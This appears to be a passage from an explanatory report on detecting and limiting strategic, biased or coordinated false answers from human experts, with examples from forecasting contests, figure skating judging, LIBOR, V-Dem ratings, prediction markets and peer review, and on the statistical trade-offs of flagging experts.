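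The other forecaster can reply with 82%, and so on until both say 100%. Neither will then want to back down, because a lower forecast would win only if the event didn't happen, which both think is 20% likely. The organisers therefore receive two forecasts of 100% from people who believe the probability is 80%.

An honest forecaster can have no chance of winning a forecasting competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by reporting a chance above 90% or below 10%.

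*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. Anyone who knows how much a forecaster exaggerates can correct for it. For example, if a forecaster always squares the odds, a belief of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes a forecast of 94% (16 to 1), and taking the square root of the odds recovers the belief. But if the forecaster reports 100%, no correction can recover the 80%.

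At least one contest winner has described doing something similar. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and what the other competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters in this contest. A knockout tournament between 68 teams has only 67 games, although they count the equivalent of 2,278 events, which is the number of possible pairings of the teams. With so few results to separate so many people, luck matters a great deal, and a bold entry benefits from it more than an honest one.

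### Standing out and blending in

Reputation can push forecasts in the opposite direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare the two pressures in a model where forecasters combine public information with private evidence. If the public information points to *μ* with precision *ν* (the inverse of its variance), and the private evidence points to *s* with precision *τ*, the honest forecast is

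(*τs* + *νμ*) / (*τ* + *ν*).

Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2%, and one economist's private evidence points to 4% but is only a third as precise. The economist's honest forecast is (4 + 3 × 2)/4 = 2.5%.

Suppose the economist wants clients to think the private evidence is accurate. Clients who expect honesty can work backwards from a forecast of 2.5% to evidence of 4%. But the economist expects growth to be about 2.5%, so evidence of 4% will probably turn out to look inaccurate. The economist would rather clients think the evidence pointed to 2.5%. An honest person with that evidence would forecast (2.5 + 3 × 2)/4 = 2.125%, so the economist reports 2.125%.

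Clients who understand the incentive will stop taking such forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters can then credibly reveal only rough information, such as whether their evidence is above or below the public expectation, so the desire to look skilled makes their forecasts worse. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested this kind of model in the laboratory and found that people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this because forecasters have less of a consensus to follow when public information is weak.

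In a contest where winners share the prize, the economist would rather be right when few others are. Moving a little away from 2.5% barely reduces the chance of being right, but it reduces the number of people to share with. With very many competitors, the weight *α* that each puts on private evidence satisfies

*να*² + *τα* − *τ* = 0.

Here that gives a weight of 0.43 instead of the honest 0.25.

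| The economist's aim | Forecast |
|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 2.5% |
| To impress clients who expect honesty | 2.125% |
| To win a large contest | 2.87% |

Organisers who have many outcomes can look for both exaggeration and herding without knowing anyone's motives. An honest forecast uses all the forecaster's information, so it should be uncorrelated with its own error (the forecast minus the outcome). If people exaggerate, their high forecasts will tend to be too high and their low ones too low, which makes the correlation positive, while shading towards the consensus makes it negative. Honest forecasts always vary less than outcomes, because nobody can foresee everything, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat this lower variation alone as a sign of herding.

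Marinovic and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. The forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. Putting the same estimates into the equation above gives a weight of 0.32 for a pure contest, so the forecasters behaved more like contestants than like people protecting a reputation.

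The forecasters may just have been overconfident. People who overestimate the quality of their private evidence also give it too much weight, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation equally well. The calculation also treats the data as independent, although the 1,318 forecasts concern only 33 annual outcomes, so a few surprising years could affect the result a lot.

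The correlation is also little help in judging any one bold forecast, because an honest expert with better evidence should depart further from the consensus. The studies that Marinovic and colleagues review differ on whether bold forecasts are less accurate. In one, older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme forecasts, which were less accurate. In another, stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those close to the consensus.

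Exaggeration can even improve a simple average. When economists forecast honestly, each includes the same public information, so the average gives it too much weight. Suppose 20 economists have independent private evidence as good as that in the example. If they all exaggerate as they would in a large contest, the mean squared error of their average falls by 39%. Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others that proves a similar result. But organisers can do better by collecting honest forecasts and correcting the weights themselves, which reduces the error by 77% in this example.

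### Linking answers to interests

Experts who answer to make a profit or advance a policy usually shift their answers in one direction, so organisers can check whether answers depend on what each expert stands to gain. Two honest experts with the same evidence should give similar answers even if one of them would profit from a high number. Organisers can only check this if they know the experts' interests or can vary them.

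Knowing experts' interests isn't always enough to identify self-serving answers, because beliefs can cause interests as well as result from them. Someone who thinks a technology will succeed may buy shares in it or take a job developing it, so shareholders who give higher forecasts than other experts may be sincere. Comparing the two groups is much more convincing when chance determines who has which interest.

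### A test for people who judge their rivals

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, designed a test for settings where people rank each other's work, such as students marking homework or applicants reviewing rival proposals. These reviewers can improve their own position by ranking strong rivals last.

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that nobody's ranking depends on their own work. The test has three steps:

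1. For each reviewer, find the position that their own work took in the final ranking. Subtract the average position it would have taken if the reviewer had ranked the others at random. Add up these differences over all reviewers.
2. Pretend that different people wrote the works, without making anyone the author of something they reviewed, and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare the real total with the pretend ones.

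First place is position 1, so a negative total means reviewers' rankings helped their own work. With 100 pretend authorships and a 5% significance level, the test indicates strategic behaviour if at most five of the pretend totals are as low as the real one. An honest reviewer's ranking may happen to help their own work, but it is just as likely to help someone else's.

If nobody is strategic, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever rule the organisers use to combine the rankings. The proof assumes that organisers assign works to reviewers at random, apart from conflicts of interest, and that reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to their own work. The second assumption may fail if good students are also good markers. In simulations of this case, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%.

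To see how people cheat, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 55 students on a graduate AI course to play a ranking game. Each student had a number from 1 to 20 representing the quality of their work, saw four other players' numbers and ranked those players. The researchers told the students to manipulate the ranking to improve their own position. The students played four rounds against computer players that ranked honestly and a fifth against each other.

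In the first round, half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which doesn't help on average. Most later learned to put their closest rivals last. For example, a student with the number 10 who sees 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12, because players with distant numbers are less likely to be competing with the student for a position.

The researchers then drew 1,000 groups of 20 students for each round and ran the test on each group, with and without impartial rankings. In this game, the impartial rankings were the true order.

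| Round | Students who put close rivals last | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 78% | 9% | 8% |

(The percentages in the second column leave out students whose strategy was unclear.)

Without impartial rankings, the test's detection rate was little better than its 5% false alarm rate, and sometimes worse. The test looks for manipulation that succeeds, and the students' tactics were designed to work against honest players. When everyone in the group is cheating, those tactics may not improve anyone's position. Impartial rankings solve this by letting the test measure how much each person would have gained if everyone else had been honest. The test still worked in simulations where these rankings contained a good deal of error.

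Stelmakh and colleagues blame the poor result in round 5 on an unlucky assignment of players to reviewers, since the test did better in simulations that drew new assignments. But the other rounds also used only one assignment each, so the 100% in round 4 may be partly good luck. Cheating would also be harder to detect among real reviewers than among students who were told to cheat, because many real reviewers would be honest.

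The test can show that a group contains strategic reviewers but can't identify them. A funding panel whose members have proposals of their own could use it to decide whether to change its rules. It would be harder to apply to forecasting panels, because organisers usually can't assign financial stakes or political goals at random.

### National bias in figure skating

Sports judges are easier to study than most experts because their nationality, which suggests whom they may favor, is public, and because several judges score the same performance. Suppose a judge scores skaters from their own country 0.3 points higher than the other judges do, and foreign skaters 0.1 points higher. The 0.1 points reflect leniency toward everyone, and the remaining 0.2 points are a sign of national bias.

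That bias could still be sincere, since judges may prefer the style they grew up with, but a sincere preference shouldn't depend on what the judge stands to gain. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges scored their compatriots higher than other judges did, and seemed to adjust this bias according to the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the score was. Ski jumping judges compensated for each other's national bias, whereas figure skating judges appeared to trade votes.

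In comments quoted in Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), Zitzewitz linked the difference to who chooses the judges. An international federation picks the Olympic ski jumping judges and tends to choose the least biased, while national federations pick the skating judges and tend to choose the most biased. Ski jumping judges show less bias at minor events, apparently to protect their chances of selection, whereas skating judges show more, perhaps because of pressure from their federations.

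At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair to the gold medal. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports that the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, described such pressure herself, saying that her federation had pressed her to favour the Russians. The Canadians later received gold medals too.

Both sports drop extreme scores, and Zitzewitz concluded that both drop too many. Dropping scores throws away information and may make vote trading easier. If a judge refuses to join a bloc, the rule can discard their honest score as an outlier. A stricter outlier rule on an expert panel would discard an informed minority in the same way.

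### Checking banks' estimates of their own costs

LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that affected loans and financial contracts around the world, depended on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. During the 2008 financial crisis, 16 banks submitted estimates for the US dollar rate each day. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest and averaged the other eight.

The banks had two reasons to misreport. Their traders held contracts that gained or lost value as the rate moved, and a high estimate during the crisis would have suggested that the bank was in trouble. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million over its submissions.

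A bank's borrowing costs should rise when investors think it is more likely to default, so outsiders could compare its submissions with the price of insuring its debt. *The Wall Street Journal* did this in May 2008 and reported that several banks' submissions looked too low. This comparison can identify banks to investigate, but a gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because the price of insurance depends on more than the bank's borrowing costs.

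A false submission could still change the average even though the calculation dropped the extremes. Suppose the 16 honest estimates are 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%, so the average of the middle eight is 3.075%. If the bank with the highest estimate submits 2.99% instead, the calculation drops that estimate, but the middle eight now run from 3.03% to 3.10% and their average falls to 3.065%. A trader who gains from a lower rate on $10 billion of three-month contracts would make about $250,000 from this change.

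### Sincere pessimism in democracy ratings

Experts can give biased answers even when they have nothing to gain from them. Political scientists have debated whether this happens in ratings of democracy. Bush and Platas have examined raters' nationality as a possible source of bias, and Little and Meng argued in 2024 that believing democracy is declining worldwide leads experts to give their own countries worse ratings.

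V-Dem tested the second claim with an experiment, which Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They asked V-Dem's experts how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in the country they knew best. Of these experts, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

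This correlation doesn't show which belief caused the other. An expert who watches democracy decline at home may assume the rest of the world is similar. The researchers therefore randomly chose about half the experts to answer the global question first, which would bring worldwide decline to mind before they judged their own country. They also asked about the quality of local restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. In the table, 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement.

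| Local trend | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Question order did not significantly change ratings of local democracy, but it made experts less positive about restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep global trends separate from their own subject. That conclusion is too strong, because the confidence interval for democracy includes −0.08, the effect on restaurants. The experiment makes a large effect on democracy ratings unlikely, but it doesn't show that they are more resistant to question order than opinions about restaurants.

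The experts' actual V-Dem ratings provide some further reassurance. Changes in these ratings between 2012 and 2023 were more closely related to experts' views of local trends than to their views of global ones. For questions in V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the coefficient was 0.16 for local trends and 0.09 for global trends.

Only 334 experts took part, about 20% of V-Dem's experts that year, and people who volunteer for an extra survey may be unusually conscientious. Several of the researchers also work on V-Dem, which published the paper in its own series, so they have an interest in finding that its ratings are sound. The researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose favourable ones.

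The experiment tested for sincere bias rather than strategy, since an expert who deliberately marked down a government would probably do so whichever question came first. To look for strategy, organisers would have to vary what experts stand to gain or lose, for example by randomly choosing whose names will appear beside their ratings. If named experts rated their own governments more favourably than unnamed experts did, that would suggest some of them were adjusting their answers.

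### Removing the reward for exaggeration

Organisers who can't detect exaggeration may be able to make it pointless. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With *n* forecasters and one event, a person's chance is

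1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

If the two forecasters who believe 80% both report it, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 100% instead, that forecaster's chance of winning is 52% when the event happens and 32% when it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 32% = 48%, so exaggerating no longer helps.

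The disadvantage is that luck plays a large part in who wins. With 100 forecasters and one event, nobody's chance of winning the prize can exceed 2%, however good their forecast. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins the prize. But reporting honestly is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters think the events are independent, which would rarely be true of questions about the economy.

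Frongillo and colleagues worked out how many events such contests need. They showed that the lotteries need far fewer than the original proof suggested, and proposed an alternative that makes a forecaster's chance of winning proportional to

e^(*η* × total score),

where *η* is a small number that the organisers choose. This version is only approximately honest. The table applies their formulas to 100 forecasters. The aim is a 95% chance that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

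| Contest | Events that are enough |
|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 |
| Lottery for each event, original proof | 17.6 million |
| Lottery for each event, improved proof | 444,000 |
| Approximately honest contest | 166,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may be enough in practice. The approximately honest contest's advantage is greatest in large groups. With 10,000 forecasters, it needs 258,000 events, while the lotteries need 68 million. Nobody in it would gain by moving a forecast more than one percentage point from their true belief.

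Even so, neither design suits a typical expert survey. Suppose the approximately honest contest has 100 questions, and one expert scores 0.1 better than another on every question, which is a very large difference. With the *η* of 0.0025 used in the table, the better expert's chance of winning is only 2.5% higher than the other's (1.025% instead of 1%, for example). For a short survey, it is simpler to pay everyone according to a proper scoring rule, without picking a winner. Witkowski and colleagues note that contests attract more publicity and involve fewer payments, but a panel that recruits experts by invitation needs these advantages less.

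None of these payments removes an expert's interest in the outcome itself, so someone who hopes to influence a government's decision may accept a smaller reward to do so.

### Disclosure and anonymity

Before the survey starts, organisers can ask experts to declare their employers, investments, funding and public positions. They can then compare the answers of people with different interests, or check whether the result changes much without those who have the most to gain. They should ask everyone the same questions, because looking into someone's interests only after seeing an unusual answer would put the most suspicion on the informed minority. Disclosure is less useful when nearly all the experts on a subject work in the same industry, because there may be few people to compare them with. It also depends on experts answering honestly.

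Anonymity can remove some motives for giving self-serving answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, so forecasters can disagree with the consensus without risking public embarrassment, though they also can't claim credit for a good forecast. The code numbers still let researchers follow each person's record over time.

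It is unclear whether anonymity makes the forecasts more honest. Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often submit numbers they have already prepared for publication. The anonymous forecasts were also even more spread out than those in a comparable survey that named its forecasters. This could mean that anonymous forecasters exaggerate more, or that they feel freer to say what they believe.

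After the 2002 scandal, figure skating stopped revealing which judge had given which score, so that judges who traded votes could no longer check whether their partners had kept the bargain. This also made it harder for the public to identify biased judges. Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from before the reform with 23 from after it, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. He could still test whether skaters did better when a compatriot was on the panel, even without knowing who gave each score.

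In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz reports that this advantage grew slightly after the reform. A guest on Alabama Public Radio (2014) put the increase at 20%. Other rules changed at the same time, so anonymity may not be the only cause, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Skating resumed naming judges beside their scores in the 2016–17 season.

If an expert panel hides names only from the public, the organisers can still compare each person's answers with their declared interests. But publishing answers anonymously won't help if an employer asks to see them before the expert submits them.

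## Limiting the damage from coordinated false answers

Even a small group of people who plan their answers together can defeat checks based on agreement, because they always agree with one another and can answer honestly except on the few questions they care about. Suppose 100 honest experts answer 300 yes-or-no questions, with five experts on each question, and are always right. Six saboteurs answer all 300 questions and are always wrong. They make up less than 6% of the panel but win every vote by six to five. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, prove that a procedure like Dawid and Skene's fails here as completely as majority voting. It starts from the majority's answers, so it rates the saboteurs as always right and the honest experts as always wrong.

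The simplest defence is for the organisers to decide who answers what. If they gave each question to five of these 106 people at random, the saboteurs would have a majority on only about one question in a thousand. But this is impractical when only a handful of people know each subject, as with V-Dem's country experts.

### Averages that limit the harm

Organisers can limit the effect of false answers without finding out who gave them. For probabilities, even the ordinary mean limits it to some extent. No answer can be below 0% or above 100%, so changing one answer out of *n* moves the mean by at most 1/*n*, or 5 percentage points in a panel of 20. Forecasts of amounts have no such limits. One economist in 20 who forecasts growth of 1,000% raises the mean by about 50 percentage points.

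The breakdown point of an aggregate is the share of false answers needed to move it arbitrarily far. For the mean of an unbounded quantity it is practically zero, since one answer is enough. For the median it is 50%, because the median stays within the range of the honest answers as long as honest people are in the majority. The trimmed mean, which LIBOR used, drops a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is that share.

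The median can still move a long way within the honest range. Suppose four members of a panel of 20 are saboteurs who all answer 0%. The median is the average of the 10th and 11th lowest answers, which are the 6th and 7th lowest of the 16 honest ones. Without the saboteurs, it would be the average of the 8th and 9th. The damage from this two-place shift depends on how far apart the honest answers are.

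The table compares two panels with 16 honest experts each. In one, the honest answers are spread evenly from 2% to 17%. In the other, half the honest experts say 5% and half say 40%. The trimmed mean leaves out the four lowest and four highest answers.

| Honest answers | Aggregate | No saboteurs | Four say 0% | Four say 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 17% | Mean | 9.5% | 7.6% | 27.6% |
| | Trimmed mean | 9.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
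| | Median | 9.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 5% or 40% | Mean | 22.5% | 18% | 38% |
| | Trimmed mean | 22.5% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| | Median | 22.5% | 5% | 40% |

In the split panel, the median does worse than the ordinary mean, and one saboteur could move the median as far as four could. The trimmed mean does reasonably well in both panels.

A trimmed mean fails once there are more saboteurs at one end than it leaves out. If it leaves out four of twenty answers at each end, a fifth saboteur's answer would be among the 12 that remain and could move the result by up to 8 points, compared with 5 for an ordinary mean. Trimming more answers protects against more saboteurs but also loses more knowledge. In the earlier panel of twenty experts, leaving out two answers at each end happens to remove the saboteurs and the careless pair, while leaving out four also removes the informed pair.

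Guo and Kong prove that the trimmed mean, which leaves out the *k* highest and *k* lowest answers, is the best choice in one narrow case. Equally accurate experts answer yes or no, the organisers turn the answers into a probability, and the loss is the absolute difference between that probability and the outcome. If there are at most *k* saboteurs, and they are a small enough share of the panel, the trimmed mean minimises the worst-case extra loss compared with someone who knows what the honest experts reported and how their evidence relates to the truth. For example, if 12 of 20 experts say yes and *k* is 4, trimming leaves eight yeses and four noes, so the forecast is 67%.

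The worst-case loss depends on the saboteurs' share of the panel, so recruiting more experts doesn't help if that share stays the same. When Guo and Kong allowed more varied answers and evidence, they found that even a small group of saboteurs could attack effectively, so their proof doesn't show that trimming is best for a panel that gives percentages.

### Penalising people whose answers conflict

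Jagabathula and colleagues also try to identify saboteurs from their answers. On every question that receives both a yes and a no, their method gives each side one penalty, which the simple version divides equally among that side's members. The five honest experts each get a fifth of a penalty per question and the six saboteurs each get a sixth, so the saboteurs look slightly more trustworthy.

A better version gives each side's whole penalty to one of its members, chosen so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. The 100 honest experts share 300 penalties, or three each, while the six saboteurs share another 300, or 50 each. To settle a question, the method compares the two people who received the penalties for it and accepts the answer of whoever has fewer in total. In this example, it gets all 300 questions right.

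Cleverer saboteurs would lie less often to avoid penalties. But if the honest experts are always right, Jagabathula and colleagues' proof implies that six saboteurs can't spoil more than 36 of the 300 answers, whatever they do. This limit is the number of penalties given to the 12 most penalised honest experts (two experts per saboteur). The limit rises if honest experts make mistakes.

No method that uses only the answers can prevent all the damage. Saboteurs can each pick an honest expert and give the opposite answer to every question that expert answers. On questions that nobody else answers, two equally large groups then contradict each other, so there is no way to tell which is honest. The number of answers at risk grows with the number of saboteurs and shrinks as more honest experts answer each question.

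Like other methods based on agreement, this one penalizes the informed minority, since an expert who is the only one to say no on ten questions gets ten penalties whatever the reason.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on five real crowdsourcing datasets, from tasks such as judging whether a tweet was positive. They removed up to ten of the most penalised workers from each dataset and reported the best result. Majority voting became more accurate in all five, by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest improvement, from 74.3% to 80.5%, came from removing two of 68 workers. These figures are optimistic because an organiser who doesn't know the true answers can't tell how many workers to remove.

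Many of the removed workers had given nearly every task the same label, or labels unrelated to the truth. Others were accurate on only one kind of task, perhaps because they had different standards. Both groups look careless or biased rather than coordinated, so the tests are weak evidence that the method would stop a real attack.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents an algorithm that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly. But each of the other workers must make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every task, which is unrealistic for an expert panel.

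### A few judgments the organisers can trust

Saboteurs may outnumber the honest experts. Suppose 30 people rate 100 research proposals, and ten of them are honest and roughly agree on the best ten proposals. The other 20 form two groups of ten, and each group agrees just as closely on a different list. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that saboteurs could do this by copying the honest ratings and shuffling which proposal each rating refers to. Organisers then can't tell from the ratings which group is honest, but they can find out by assessing a few proposals themselves.

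Their method relies on the fact that if at least a third of the raters are honest, there can be at most three separate groups as large as the honest one. The organisers therefore need only enough ratings of their own to choose between these groups. The calculation is harder in practice because each person rates only some of the items, and two people may have none in common, so the method uses the pattern of all the ratings to estimate which items each person would put at the top.

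The unreliable raters can collude and can know exactly how the honest ones behave. The honest raters' errors must be independent, but some raters can be stricter than others as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order as the organisers.

Let α be the share of honest raters, β the share of items the organisers want to select, and ε the loss of quality they will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the selected items will be at most ε worse on average than the true best if each person rates on the order of

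1/(βα³ε⁴)

items and the organisers rate on the order of

ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

If there are as many raters as items, neither number grows with the size of the panel, so the organisers of a very large project would have no more to check than those of a smaller one.

The number of ratings required can still be very large. If half the raters are honest and the organisers want the best tenth of the items with a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give 800,000 ratings per person and about 5,300 by the organisers, before multiplying by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving the share of honest raters would multiply the number of ratings per person by eight. Steinhardt and colleagues think that this number could probably be lower, but that the organisers' number is close to the minimum. The theorem shows that the approach can work in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a panel of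 30.

The timing of the organisers' ratings is more useful to a small panel. After everyone else has answered, the organisers randomly choose what to check. Experts can often recognise seed questions, but nobody can prepare for a check that hasn't been chosen yet. A panel that assesses proposals or evidence could easily copy this method, but one that forecasts outcomes in 2050 couldn't.

This approach also makes the organisers' own judgment the standard. If they share the majority's mistake, their ratings will count against the informed minority.

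### Experiments with manipulated markets

There is more evidence on deliberate manipulation from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to distort prices. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders changed the offers they were willing to accept.

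In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) asked outsiders to forecast the value of assets from their market prices. Some traders had an incentive to mislead the forecasters and evidently tried, but the researchers found no evidence that the forecasts got worse. Manipulators may even improve market accuracy, because in Hanson and Oprea's (2009) model, in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, their bets make it more profitable for others to become informed.

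The effects of manipulation lasted much longer in a large field experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets on the website Manifold to three groups. They placed bets that raised the probability by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and they placed no bets in the third. People on Manifold traded with play money that they could convert into donations to charity, and each of the experiment's bets cost the equivalent of $2 at most.

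| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

After two months, other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. This time they moved prices by 4 points and followed them for about a week. The results were broadly similar.

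One likely reason is that traders treat the price as information. If someone sees a probability rise from 30% to 35%, they may assume that another trader knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their changes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. Within a week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the others. It shrank by 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting website, and by 23% for the rest. Both differences fit the explanation, but neither is significant at the 5% level.

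Panels lack the main protection that markets have, which is that traders can make money by correcting a false price. An expert who notices a false answer gains nothing, and the answer keeps its full weight until the organisers act. But a saboteur on a panel has only one vote, while a rich manipulator in a market can keep betting.

Just as traders learn from the price, members of some panels see the group's answer and can then revise their own. Suppose 18 honest experts say 5% and two saboteurs say 100%. The mean is 14.5% and the median is 5%. If the organisers show everyone the mean and each honest expert moves 30% of the way towards it, the honest experts' answers and the median both rise to 7.85%. The saboteurs have now shifted the median, which they did not affect in the first round. The organisers could have prevented this by showing the median instead of the mean.

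Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which decision makers trusted market prices less when they suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the market. Organisers should therefore have good evidence before they announce that saboteurs may have joined a panel.

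### Known attacks and multiple accounts

Very few cases of coordinated sabotage of an expert panel are known, and none seems to be well documented for forecasting panels or Delphi studies, in which experts answer in several rounds and see summaries of each other's answers. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because successful ones might go unnoticed.

Open crowds provide clearer examples. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest to find ten balloons. According to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), most of the reports the winning team received were false, and some included fabricated photographs. In DARPA's 2011 contest to reassemble shredded documents, a team from the University of California at San Diego lost its lead after repeated, coordinated attacks. A team member recalls in the Nautilus article *How Crowdsourcing Turned on Me* that thousands of hours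 of work disappeared in seconds. Expert panels are less exposed to this kind of attack because members normally can't change each other's answers.

One person with several accounts can imitate a coordinated group, and enough false accounts can defeat a median or trimmed mean even if one person runs them all. In a panel of 20 honest experts, six false accounts are enough to get at least one false answer into a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 20% of answers, and 21 are enough to control the median. Openly recruited panels therefore need identity checks even if they use a robust aggregate.

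The closest documented case involves reviewers of scientific papers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, a platform many AI conferences use, found 94 fake reviewer profiles in investigations in 2024 and 2025. Researchers had posed as other researchers to give their own papers favourable reviews, and some had created several profiles. They were strategic rather than adversarial, since they wanted their papers accepted, but the effect on the reviews was much the same.

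All 94 profiles had a confirmed, working email address, and 92 of the addresses were from reputable universities. A work address is therefore weaker proof of identity than it seems. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that applicants control the accounts from which they submitted earlier papers, asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers, and looking closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline. They also warn that conferences often reuse reviewer lists, so an undetected impostor may be invited year after year.

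According to *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, a large number of responses arriving at the same time is one warning sign of impostors. These responses could equally come from one person with many accounts or from readers of a popular newsletter that has just mentioned the survey.

Colluders who use their real names are harder to find. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested detection algorithms on data about which papers reviewers had asked to review, with artificial groups of colluders added because nobody has reliable data on real ones. When ten colluders asked to review all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects had an average overlap of only 31% with the true group. An algorithm that named five of the colluders and five innocent reviewers would score about the same.

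## Deciding whether to remove, down-weight or query a flagged expert

Most checks flag some careful and honest people, so organisers need a rule for handling flagged contributors. The simplest rule is to remove them all. Whether that does more good than harm depends on how many bad contributors the panel has and how much it would lose by removing a good one, neither of which the check can measure.

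### How many flagged experts are careful

If a check catches 80% of careless experts but also flags 10% of careful ones, then in a panel of 100 with 10 careless experts it will flag, on average, eight careless experts and nine careful ones. More than half of those 17 flags are false positives. If only five of the 100 experts are careless, the same check will flag, on average, four careless experts and 9.5 careful ones, so about 70% of the flags are false positives.

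In general, if a share *c* of the panel is careless, and the check flags a share *s* of careless experts and a share *f* of the rest, the probability that a flagged expert is careless is

*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

A second check of the same quality can help a great deal. The table assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

| Careless experts | Who gets a flag | Careless flagged | Careful flagged | Careful share of flags |
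|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anyone who fails the single check | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 10 | Anyone who fails both checks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 10 | Anyone who fails either check | 9.6 | 17.1 | 64% |
| 5 | Anyone who fails the single check | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 5 | Anyone who fails both checks | 3.2 | 0.95 | 23% |
| 5 | Anyone who fails either check | 4.8 | 18.05 | 79% |

Requiring two failures nearly eliminates false positives, but it misses 36% of the careless experts instead of 20%, as well as any attentive saboteurs.

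Organisers can use each result to update the odds that an expert is careless. Failing this check multiplies those odds by 80/10, or eight, and passing it multiplies them by 20/90. In the panel with 10 careless experts, the odds start at 1 to 9, so one failure makes them 8 to 9 (a probability of 47%) and two make them 64 to 9 (88%). An expert who fails one check and passes the other has only a 16% chance of being careless, so removing that expert for the single failure would be a mistake.

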